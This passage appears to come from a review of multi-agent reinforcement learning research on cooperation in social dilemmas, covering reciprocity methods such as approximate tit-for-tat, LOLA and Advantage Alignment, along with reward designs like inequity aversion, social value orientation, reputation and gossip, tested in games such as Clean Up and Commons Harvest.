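Du and colleagues call an agent a naive learner if it treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Each update then moves its policy towards whatever would have earned more reward against the partner's existing policy. With q fixed in the formula above, lowering p always increases the agent's reward, so the update shifts its policy towards red.

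Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a plain matrix game that two players play repeatedly. They gave the learners exact gradients, the true directions in which to change their policies to raise their returns, to rule out noise and poor exploration as causes of defection. Over 50 training runs, naive learners still mostly learned to defect against each other.

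Memory is necessary for reciprocity, but it isn't enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, point out that two agents with perfect memories can still defect forever, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

Reciprocity is hard to learn because neither agent benefits from its part until the other is doing its own. An agent benefits from cooperating if its partner reciprocates, and the partner benefits from reciprocating if the agent adjusts its behaviour in response. Early in training, agents do neither, so one that happens to cooperate is exploited, and one that happens to retaliate doesn't change its partner's behaviour. Both would have to start behaving conditionally by chance at about the same time, and continue long enough for the rewards to show.

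### A reciprocator built by hand

Lerer and Peysakhovich avoided the problem by building one of the two sides themselves. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy and a defecting policy by playing against a copy of itself. Each copy receives the sum of both players' rewards when learning the cooperative policy, and only its own reward when learning the defecting one.

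A hand-written rule switches between them. At every step the agent compares the partner's action a with the action c that the cooperative policy would have chosen, and calculates a debit:

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, c).

Here Q is the partner's expected future reward if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the difference by simulating many copies of the game, half starting with a and half with c. It adds up the debits, and once the total passes a threshold, it defects for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what the partner gained, where α is greater than 1. If the gain was 1 point, α is 2 and each step of defection lowers the partner's reward by 0.1, the punishment lasts 21 steps. The agent then resumes cooperating and resets the total to zero.

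The main test was Coins, in which each player has an incentive to take the other's coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs and played 1,000 matches for each pairing of strategies.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with what a defector would get | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
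| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only approximate tit-for-tat made cooperation the better option for its partner. The grim trigger failed because it responded to the partner's actions instead of their effects. It defected permanently as soon as the partner's move differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have made, so it could defect against a cooperator who was only taking a different route to the same coin.

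Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it. When the partner always cooperated or always defected, the learner took coins of both colours. When the partner played approximate tit-for-tat, the learner learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and both players ended up with more. Only the partner differed between these runs, so this is good evidence that an agent can learn to cooperate from its own reward alone if its partner already reciprocates. The reciprocator did not learn when to retaliate, because the designers had written that rule.

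The method also needs a game it can simulate and a single obvious way to cooperate. Clean Up has no single obvious way because a group can do equally well with different agents cleaning the river, and an agent that expects one division of labour may mistake another for defection.

### Rewarding agents for matching others

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built reciprocity into the reward. They trained "innovators", which learn from the game's reward alone, alongside "imitators", which also receive a reward for matching the innovator's level of niceness.

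Niceness measures what one player's action does for another. While playing, an imitator trains a network to predict its own future reward from the innovator's situation, with and without knowledge of the innovator's action. The niceness of action a in state s is the difference between the predictions:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

V is the imitator's expected future reward before the innovator acts, and Q is the same quantity given the action. If the innovator takes a coin and the imitator's expected reward drops from 10 to 8, that action has a niceness of −2. The imitator adds up the innovator's actions so far, with older ones counting less, to get a running total N. It applies the same network to its own actions, and its extra reward is

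−(N of imitator − N of innovator)².

With a discount of 0.9 per step, the stolen coin still counts for −1.62 two steps later. An imitator whose own total is 0 then has an extra reward of −2.62 before rescaling, and it can reduce that loss by being less nice. If the innovator behaves well again, the effect of the old offence shrinks and being nasty starts to lower the imitator's reward. In a second version of the imitator, Eccles and colleagues replaced the network with a hand-written measure, such as the number of coins wrongly taken.

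In Coins, the network learned to assign an average of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and almost exactly 0 to taking one's own. Both kinds of imitator led to more cooperation than selfish training did, though Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that approximate tit-for-tat does better in this game. They suggest that its abrupt switch between two policies gives a learning partner a clearer signal than gradual matching does.

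Their method could, however, handle five players and games without a single cooperative policy. In Clean Up, one innovator played with four imitators. In a typical episode after training, the innovator went to clean the river from time to time, several imitators followed, and everyone then ate. To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict all the agents' actions and measured how strongly it linked each pair. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's influence was plain, with a link from innovator to imitator of 0.97, against about 0.3 for other pairs. With learned niceness, the influence was modest, with a link of 0.35, against 0.21 to 0.22 for other pairs and 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents.

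Two further tests support reciprocity as the cause. Imitators that copied the innovator's general habits, without the niceness reward, did no better than selfish agents. When several copies of a trained innovator kept learning together without imitators, they soon cleaned less. The innovator's own reward had led it to cooperate only while its partners were trained on a different reward.

### Shaping a partner's learning

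Opponent shaping changes the learning rule but not the game's rewards. Each agent takes into account how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase

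V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner would take next, ∇₂ is the direction in θ₂ along which V₂ rises fastest, and η is the step size. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent's update gains an extra term, which multiplies how much a change in the partner's policy would help the agent by how the agent's own policy alters the partner's next update. If an agent answers cooperation with cooperation, its partner's next update will favour cooperation, and the extra term credits the agent for that.

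In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, whereas naive learners learned to defect. The LOLA agents also cooperated in a grid game, even when each had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour.

Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, note that a LOLA agent models its partner as naive even when the partner is another LOLA agent, so both make false predictions. They call the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, and Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, proposed other fixes. Instead of predicting the partner's learning update, LOQA assumes that the partner favours actions with a high expected return and calculates how the agent can change those returns.

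Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced all this to a small change in an ordinary learning rule. The advantage of a move is how much better it turns out for a player than that player could expect beforehand. Standard algorithms make an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ · [discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages] · A₂(t),

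where A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ the usual discount and β the weight of the new term. The sum in brackets is a record of how well things have gone for the agent so far. Its sign decides whether the agent learns to help or to harm:

| How the agent has fared so far | Action that benefits the partner | Action that harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Becomes more likely | Becomes less likely |
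| Worse than expected | Becomes less likely | Becomes more likely |

Suppose an action harms the agent by 0.3 and benefits its partner by 0.5, and βγ is 0.5. If the past sum is +2, the total is −0.3 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = +0.2, and the agent learns to take the action. If the past sum is −2, the total is −0.8, and it learns not to. The learning rule itself is reciprocal, so tit-for-tat is a less surprising outcome than it was for LOLA. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra terms in LOLA and LOQA have much the same form.

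They also proved that the new term vanishes when the two policies are already a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing alone. They present this as a strength because the rule won't disturb a stable outcome. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term can steer agents away from defection early on but has no effect once both always defect.

Advantage Alignment agents learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a version of Coins, they cooperated with one another and did not let a constant defector exploit them. Duque and colleagues also trained them on the open map of Commons Harvest, where they scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and none of the other algorithms scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so it indicates what the method can achieve more than how it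 usually performs. The score also measures apples eaten alongside two greedy bots, and agents can earn it through restraint without reciprocating.

The rule needs an estimate of A₂, which Duque and colleagues obtained by giving the algorithm the partner's rewards during training. A self-interested learner in Melting Pot does not have this information.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) chose the method to train language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment decisions among more than two agents, with one extra term for each co-player.

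### Extortion as a route to cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) traced step by step how two agents that each try to manipulate the other end up cooperating in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

A learning-aware agent was first paired with naive learners and learned to extort them. It rewarded a partner's cooperation just enough to make more cooperation worthwhile, and defected often enough to keep the larger share. When two extortioners were then paired, each made cooperation more profitable than defection for the other, and both shifted towards cooperation. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents went through both stages at once and settled on cooperation. A group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because, without naive learners responding to them, the agents could not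 discover that they could influence a partner.

This also explains why LOLA agents behave differently depending on how many of their partner's future updates they simulate. Meulemans and colleagues found that the agents cooperated when they simulated only a few. When they simulated many, the modelled partner drifted far from the real one and became easy to extort, so both agents tried to extort each other and did badly.

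COALA-PG, the learning rule that Meulemans and colleagues propose, doesn't need to know the partner's parameters or assume how the partner updates them. The agent plays a series of episodes and remembers all of them, so it can see its partner change. If a naive partner learns from a batch of 100 games played in parallel, one action by the agent directly affects the rest of one game, but it also affects the later episodes of all 100 through the partner's next update. COALA-PG therefore credits the action with the agent's later rewards across the whole batch. The same neural networks learned to defect when trained with an earlier rule that gave the current game too much weight.

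Meulemans and colleagues also tested agents in a simplified two-player version of the grid game Clean Up. Agents trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group earned more than agents trained with the earlier rules, zapped each other less and divided the cleaning more evenly. But the COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do most of the cleaning. A test that pairs these agents only with one another would therefore show their cooperation but miss their exploitation of simpler partners.

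### Reading a partner within an episode

COALA-PG still requires two classes of agent, one that learns quickly and one that watches it learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents use ordinary reinforcement learning on their own rewards, but with a different range of partners.

Each agent plays 100-round games of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, half with another learning agent and half with a fixed player. The fixed player's strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has. To do well, it must infer this from the first rounds and adapt in the rest, using only the history of the game while its network stays unchanged.

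Averaged over ten runs, both of the learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried led learning agents to cooperate with each other. When the fixed players were removed, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the fixed players stayed but each agent knew from the start of the game whom it was facing, apparently because an agent that already knows its partner's type has no need to read the partner's behaviour and respond to it.

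Further experiments support this explanation. Agents trained only against fixed players learned to find the best reply to each one within a game. New agents trained against one of these adaptable players learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt. When two of these extorting agents then trained together, they moved towards cooperation, as in the work of Meulemans and colleagues. Here, each agent learns both quickly, within a game, and slowly, across games.

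When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players for one of the two algorithms, they also changed its initial training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. The other algorithm has no initial training stage and gives a cleaner test, but its extortioners sometimes went back to defecting after they had begun to cooperate.

This result partly explains how reciprocity can start when no other learner reciprocates yet. Some of the random fixed players respond to cooperation, so an agent can learn that responding to a partner increases its reward before any other learner has discovered this. However, the result is for a matrix game, in which cooperating takes a single action and the partner sees it at once. In *Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix*, an agent has to gather items for many steps before its choice takes effect, and its partner has to infer that choice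 from what it saw or from the reward it received.

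## What makes agents share the work of a public good?

An agent with a single partner can respond to a defection by withholding its own cooperation. In Clean Up, five or seven agents depend on the same river, so an agent that stops cleaning to punish a free rider also punishes the other cleaners. Agents trained only on their own rewards mostly leave the river dirty or clean it too late. Groups have shared the work more fully when researchers added a term to each agent's reward, usually based on how much the other agents earn or clean.

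### The river and the orchard

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, describe the game with two rules. Let F be the polluted fraction of the river. The probability that an apple regrows in a given step is

p × (H − F) / (H − L),

where p is the highest growth rate, H is the pollution level at which growth stops, and L is the level at which growth is fastest. The second rule adds a unit of pollution with a fixed probability at every step until F reaches H. For learning agents, they set p to 0.03, H to 0.32, L to 0 and the probability of new pollution to 0.5. Apples therefore grow at half speed when 16 per cent of the river is polluted, and not at all at 32 per cent. A new unit of pollution arrives every second step on average, so somebody has to keep removing it.

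Training episodes begin with an empty orchard and a river just polluted enough to stop apples growing. The cleaning beam has a short range, so an agent has to walk to the river to start growth. In the seven-player Melting Pot version, growth stops at 40 per cent pollution. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, note that at least two agents must clean at once to reduce pollution.

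Suppose an agent gives up 6 apples it could have picked to do a spell of cleaning, which makes 20 extra apples grow for five agents to share equally. The group gains 14 apples, but the cleaner gets back only 4 of the 6 it gave up. If all five do a spell, each ends up 14 apples better off. A self-interested agent still learns to clean less, because it gets more reward whenever it leaves the cleaning to someone else. The cleaner also loses apples at once, while the new ones appear later and partly depend on what others do, so an agent may fail to connect them with its cleaning even when cleaning would increase its own reward.

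People face the same incentives. In the 2025 experiment, when all five members of a group cleaned for at least 76 steps, they ate 372 apples each on average. A free rider whose four groupmates all cleaned that much ate 465. When nobody reached 76 steps, the average was 110.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained selfish agents in groups of five. The agents soon learned to stop fining one another with the punishment beam, but they never learned to keep the river clean, and their combined return ended at about −10. Willis and colleagues' selfish agents, which had first learned to clean and harvest in a one-player version of the game, did better. In a recorded episode, three of the seven cleaned at the start, left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared, and went back to cleaning only after pollution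 had stopped apples from growing. Selfish agents elsewhere may therefore fail partly because they never discover what cleaning does, but these agents had learned this and still did not maintain the river.

### Taking turns or fixed roles

Five agents can keep a river clean by each spending a fifth of their time cleaning, or two can clean full time while the other three eat apples. Both arrangements can produce the same number of apples, but in the second the cleaners get none unless the others share.

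In 2025, Hughes and colleagues scored turn-taking from the order in which players entered the river. Each entry gets a value based on how many entries other players have made since that player's last one: 1 for none, then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and 0 for four or more. The turn-taking score is 1 minus the average value. Five players in strict rotation score 1, two players who alternate score 0.25, and one player who makes every entry scores 0. Players who enter in random order, each equally likely to be next, would score about 0.59, so a middling score is not evidence of a rota. The score also counts entries rather than time spent in the river, so a full-time cleaner that enters once and never leaves hardly affects it.

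### Guilt and envy

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of human fairness from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Their agents lose reward when they earn more than others, which the paper loosely calls guilt, and when they earn less, which it calls envy. With N players, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, the sums run over the other players, α is the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. Players eat at different moments, so comparing single rewards would be meaningless. The formula instead compares e, a running total of each player's rewards in which older ones count for less. Every agent has to be able to see this total for every other player.

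For example, suppose there are five agents and β is 0.05, the value that worked best. Three agents each have a running total of 10, and two cleaners have 0. Guilt lowers the reward of each agent with 10 by 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25 on that step. Such an agent can reduce this penalty by eating less, or by cleaning so that the others catch up.

In groups of five, guilt raised both the amount of cleaning and the collective return when enough agents had it. Envy did not help. An envious agent loses reward while it cleans and others eat, and it can end that loss most directly by going back to the orchard. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt works because it penalises a free rider as soon as it pulls ahead, before the harm from free riding arrives, so the agent does not have to work out a long chain of consequences.

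One reviewer of Hughes and colleagues' paper welcomed inequity aversion as a simple heuristic that researchers can add to many systems, in contrast to learning everything from scratch. That description is fair, since the designers built in the agents' dislike of being ahead. The reward has no term for cleaning, so the agents learned for themselves that cleaning narrows the gap. Hughes and colleagues defend building in this dislike by citing evidence that many people have such preferences, and they offer the model as a partial explanation of human cooperation.

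This leaves open where the preference would come from in a population that lacked it. Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which simulated evolution set the strength of agents' altruistic preferences in Clean Up. These preferences did not evolve when each agent's fitness depended only on its own reward, but they could evolve when the fitness of group members was linked.

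### Aiming for a share

McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target for how reward should divide between itself and the rest of its group. Social psychologists call such a preference a social value orientation. The agent measures the actual division as an angle,

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and learns from its own reward minus w × |θ* − θ|, where θ* is its target and w, set to 0.1 in Clean Up, is the weight of the preference. A target of 0° means that it wants everything for itself, 45° an equal split and 90° everything for the others. At 75°, the others should earn 3.7 times as much as the agent.

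Each population had 30 agents, and each episode used five of them. In uniform populations, all 30 agents had the same target. In mixed populations, the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the mean collective return in Clean Up after training.

| Average target | Uniform population | Mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −10 | – |
| 15° | – | 0 |
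| 30° | – | 2 |
| 45° | 1 | 6 |
| 60° | – | 319 |
| 75° | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 564 | – |

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because the best mixed populations earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. But the populations in that comparison differ in average target as well as diversity. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population share, neither produced much. The gain at 75° might come partly from agents that are generous but still have some incentive to collect apples.

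A few of the uniform altruists also received most of the reward. McKee and colleagues attribute this kind of outcome to agents that take on the public work regardless of who else is in the group. They consider such specialisation a failure of training, because the agent has learned to do one job rather than to respond to the other agents. As with guilt, the designers chose the preference, and the agents had to learn that cleaning satisfied it.

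### Separating altruism from fairness

An agent can care about how much others receive without caring how evenly the group divides it. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave the two concerns separate settings. For two agents, the quantity each tries to raise is

u = (a × R₁^ρ + (1 − a) × R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R₁ is the agent's own future return and R₂ its partner's. A lower a makes the agent more altruistic. When ρ is 1, u is a plain weighted average, and lowering ρ makes unequal returns count for less.

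They used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, an equal split of 100 apples is worth 50 to the agent. A split that gives the agent 10 and its partner 90 is worth 51, and one that gives the agent 90 and its partner 10 is worth only 22. If ρ were 1, the two unequal splits would be worth 66 and 34. The agent would then clearly prefer to clean while its partner ate, which is how altruism alone can lead to fixed roles.

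Wei and colleagues ran each method ten times in a hard version of Clean Up, where half of all attempts to clean failed. An agent counted as a cleaner if it cleaned at least 50 times per episode.

| Reward | Runs where both agents cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

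In every run with selfish agents, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode, and a shared reward did not change this. In the normal version of the game, the combined preference led both agents to clean in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for inequity aversion.

Increasing altruism alone raised total cleaning, but equality collapsed when altruism became extreme. Increasing concern for fairness alone left total cleaning almost unchanged but spread the work and the apples more evenly. With only two agents, however, each has only one other to compare itself with, and a free rider is easier to identify than in a larger group.

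Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, tried a different fair objective with seven agents. If Vᵢ is agent i's expected return, it tries to raise

log Vᵢ + k × Σ log Vⱼ,

where the sum covers all the other agents and k sets how much they matter. Because of the logarithm, raising a poor agent's return from 1 to 2 is worth as much as raising a rich one's from 50 to 100. The learning rule has the same effect, since it divides each agent's gains by what that agent already expects to earn.

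With k = 1, all seven agents pursue the same goal. Their groups ate about 120 apples per episode, divided fairly evenly. Groups trained to maximise the plain total of rewards ate about 40, and only two of their agents ever harvested, while the others cleaned or did nothing. Xu and colleagues explain that these groups did worse because a shared reward gives an agent credit for apples unrelated to its own actions, so it learns little about what to do. The fair objective worked even better at k = 0.7, where agents gave their own returns somewhat more weight.

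The total of 40 is probably low more because learning was difficult than because of the goal itself. Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 steps, in episodes of 100 steps, and they suggest that newer algorithms might do better with the plain total. They also acknowledge that apples grew too easily for seven agents to create real scarcity, and that they have not proved that their learning rules converge.

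### Judging others' rewards from one's own experience

Most of these methods require an agent to know the other agents' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. During training, its agents see what other players observe and do, but each receives only its own reward. An agent learns to predict that reward from its own experience, then uses what it has learned to estimate its neighbours' rewards. If it has learned that stepping on an apple gives a reward of 1, it estimates that a neighbour on an apple also receives 1. These estimates replace the neighbours' true rewards in preferences such as inequity aversion.

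Mohamed and colleagues also added a look-ahead, which mattered as much as the first change. In it, the agent estimates how much it would go on to earn in its neighbour's position. They added this because a running total of past rewards makes an agent that has just cleaned the river look poor, although apples are about to grow for it. Without the look-ahead, inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards often judged themselves too far ahead. When the penalty for being ahead was strong, they stopped eating altogether.

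The main tests in Clean Up used groups of five agents, with eight training runs per method. Purely benevolent agents, which saw the true rewards and gained whenever the others did well, ate the most apples, at 1,530 per episode for the group. But the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. Inequity-averse agents with self-referenced estimates and the look-ahead ate about 12 per cent fewer apples in total, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples.

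To put production and fairness in one number, Mohamed and colleagues calculate Nash welfare. In Clean Up it is

exp[(1/N) × Σ log(1 + Rᵢ)] − 1,

where Rᵢ is agent i's return averaged over many episodes, negative averages counting as zero. This long average matters because it distinguishes agents that swap roles between episodes from agents that always keep the same one. If all agents earn the same, Nash welfare equals that amount, and it falls sharply when anyone earns close to nothing. It was 270 for the agents that shared the work and 70 for the more productive group of eaters and cleaners.

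The inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating when each could see only the 15 by 15 cells around it. Their estimates of past rewards were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead was wrong about neighbours whose surroundings they couldn't see, so they reacted to reward gaps that did not exist. Benevolent agents that used the estimates to adjust their learning updates rather than their rewards kept up their production. In another test, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the others and so ended with about twice the return, whichever method the group used.

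These agents still start with a preference their designers gave them. Mohamed and colleagues claim only that agents can act on such a preference without access to anyone else's reward, and the results with a full view support that.

### How much self-interest the game tolerates

The strength of a preference is usually a matter of trial and error. Willis and colleagues instead tried to measure the least concern for others that is enough. Their agents agree in advance to exchange a fixed part of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own return and divides the rest equally, so that it ends up with

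s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ,

where the sum is over the other agents. At s = 1 everyone is selfish, and at s = 1/n they all have the same reward. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which cooperating is still each agent's best choice.

This game is too large for anyone to calculate that value, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with seven selfish agents, lowered s in stages and looked for the value at which the group's total reward was no longer significantly below the best they measured. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn their selfish habits.

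The estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up and between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest. At s = 0.25, an agent gains twice as much from an apple it eats as from one that a neighbour eats. If its own apples count for much more than that, the group starts to neglect the river again. By this measure Clean Up is slightly harder to resolve than Commons Harvest, but the evidence for this difference is weak. The estimates rest on five training runs, and Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. The Clean Up result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so the two games would have had the same range under the more common threshold of 0.05.

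The figure reflects how agents learn as well as what would be rational for them. New groups that had never settled into selfish play learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s, though more slowly.

After training with exchanged rewards, one agent in a recorded Clean Up game cleaned full-time, eating no apples but receiving part of the reward for every apple the others ate. Such a role need not be unfair. At s = 0.25, the seven agents earned an average total of 4,613. If six of them had eaten equal shares of that and the seventh had only cleaned, the cleaner would have received about 577 after the exchange and each eater about 673. A benevolent reward leads an agent to clean for others' benefit, and this contract also gives it part of the reward they earn as a result. In real use, though, somebody would have to make the agents accept the contract.

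### Reputation among people and agents

Rewards and contracts of this kind are hard to test on people because experimenters can't quickly change people's preferences. In their 2025 experiment, Hughes and colleagues instead varied whether players could tell who was cleaning. They recruited 120 people, placed them in 24 groups of five and paid them according to their scores. Every group played seven episodes under each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike, and people saw only their own bar.

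They then built learning agents with a concern for reputation. An agent's extra reward is

−a × max(c̄ − c, 0) − b × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c measures how much it has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The weight a is between 2.4 and 3.0, and b is between 0.16 and 0.20, so falling behind the average costs about 15 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount. For the anonymous condition, the designers added heavy noise to what agents could observe of one another's cleaning. They trained 120 agents for each condition and tested them in groups of five.

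| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's return | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People's episodes were twice as long as the agents' and their apples grew at a different rate, so the two groups can be compared only on the differences between conditions. Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. The paper's statement that anonymity "destroys cooperation" overstates the result for people, who still did 85 per cent as much cleaning when anonymous. The experiment also changed the colours and the bars together, so it can't separate the effect of being recognisable from the effect of seeing everyone's record.

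The territoriality score, which is higher when players keep to separate parts of the river, fell when players were identifiable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that both people and agents organised the work by taking turns. This is convincing for the agents, whose turn-taking score of 0.75 is well above the 0.59 that a random order would give. The people's score of 0.62 is barely above that level, which suggests that most members of a group did some cleaning but is weak evidence of a rota. Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more, and in a statistical analysis turn-taking accounted for just under half of the agents' gain from being identifiable and about 30 per cent of the people's.

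Hughes and colleagues argue that agents learn to take turns cleaning the river, rather than each cleaning its own stretch, because turn-taking is easier to discover by chance. An agent in the orchard sees a cleaner leave the river and apples become scarce soon afterwards, so it can learn when to go and clean. Five agents that are still moving at random will almost never keep to five separate stretches of river, so they have almost no chance to learn that dividing it would work.

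Of the rewards described here, this one comes closest to having cooperation built in, because it measures cleaning directly. Hughes and colleagues reply that the extra reward is never positive, so agents can gain only by eating apples, and that by the end of training it is small compared with the reward from apples. In their view, it only helps the agents discover cleaning. However, a penalty can control behaviour even when agents rarely incur it, as a parking fine does on a street where everyone parks legally. The reward also discourages fixed roles, since a full-time eater would always be below the average. It doesn't specify whether agents should divide the work by time or by place, so their choice to take turns is a genuine finding.

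Hughes and colleagues also list the other preferences that have produced cleaning, including inequity aversion and social value orientation. These preferences depend on how rewards are distributed, regardless of who receives them, so they don't predict that hiding identities would reduce cooperation. The reputation model does predict this, which counts in its favour as an account of the human data. But it requires every agent to know from the start that cleaning earns a good reputation.

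### Gossip

Reputation can also spread by word of mouth. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026), agents judge the neighbours they can see, then average their opinions with those of other agents within a certain distance. *Gossip Agents* studied them in a Prisoner's Dilemma with 15 agents, regrouped at random into tables of five each round, and an apple-harvesting game with 10 agents, but not in Clean Up.

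An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer's opinion of a player rises when that player cooperates and falls when the player defects against an observer who cooperated. An agent's reputation is the recent average of everyone's opinion of it, and is added to the agent's reward at every step.

Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds with reputation, but always ended up defecting without it. Much of this effect comes from adding reputation to the payoff. Among cooperators, an agent earns 2 per round by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Once its reputation has settled at 1 or −1, the totals become 3 and 2, so cooperation pays better even if nobody treats a defector any differently. How far opinions spread made little difference, perhaps because the constant regrouping let each agent observe most of the others directly.

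Distance mattered more in the harvesting game. Agents with reputation earned more than 110 each, compared with about 50 without it, even when they exchanged no opinions. Wider gossip raised returns further and made agents spread their harvest over more of the episode. But when opinions reached everyone, returns became less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that others would then zap an agent with a bad reputation wherever it went, leaving it little chance to recover. Limited gossip kept most of the benefit without that loss of equality. These results assume that agents report their opinions truthfully, but an agent competing for the same apples would have a reason to lie.

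## When do agents restrain themselves and respect one another's territory?

Unlike keeping a river clean, which takes work, keeping an orchard alive only requires agents to leave some apples on the trees. Agents that learn from their own rewards rarely show this restraint in an open field, where any apple they leave may go to another agent. They have kept orchards productive mainly by driving one another away. An agent that controls a patch alone can then learn to pick it sparingly.

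### How apples grow back

In Commons Harvest, an empty cell can grow a new apple only while other apples remain within two cells. If the probability of growth is p per step, the average wait is 1/p steps. The table compares the rule in Agapiou and colleagues' version with the more generous one in Perolat and colleagues' earlier game from 2017.

| Apples nearby | Commons Harvest: chance per step | Average wait | 2017 game: chance per step | Average wait |
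|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never grows | 0 | Never grows |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 2 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.025 | 40 steps | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.025 | 40 steps | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Suppose a patch in Commons Harvest has five cells arranged in a cross, so that each cell is within range of the other four. One agent has the patch to itself. It chooses how many apples to leave and eats every additional apple as soon as it appears.

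| Apples left standing | Average wait for the next apple in the patch | Apples eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 steps | 25 |
| 3 | 20 steps | 50 |
| 2 | 67 steps | 15 |
| 1 | 250 steps | 4 |
| 0 | Never | 0 |

The agent does best by leaving three apples in the patch. Eating them would reward it immediately, but if it leaves them, it earns as much within about 60 steps and can then keep eating.

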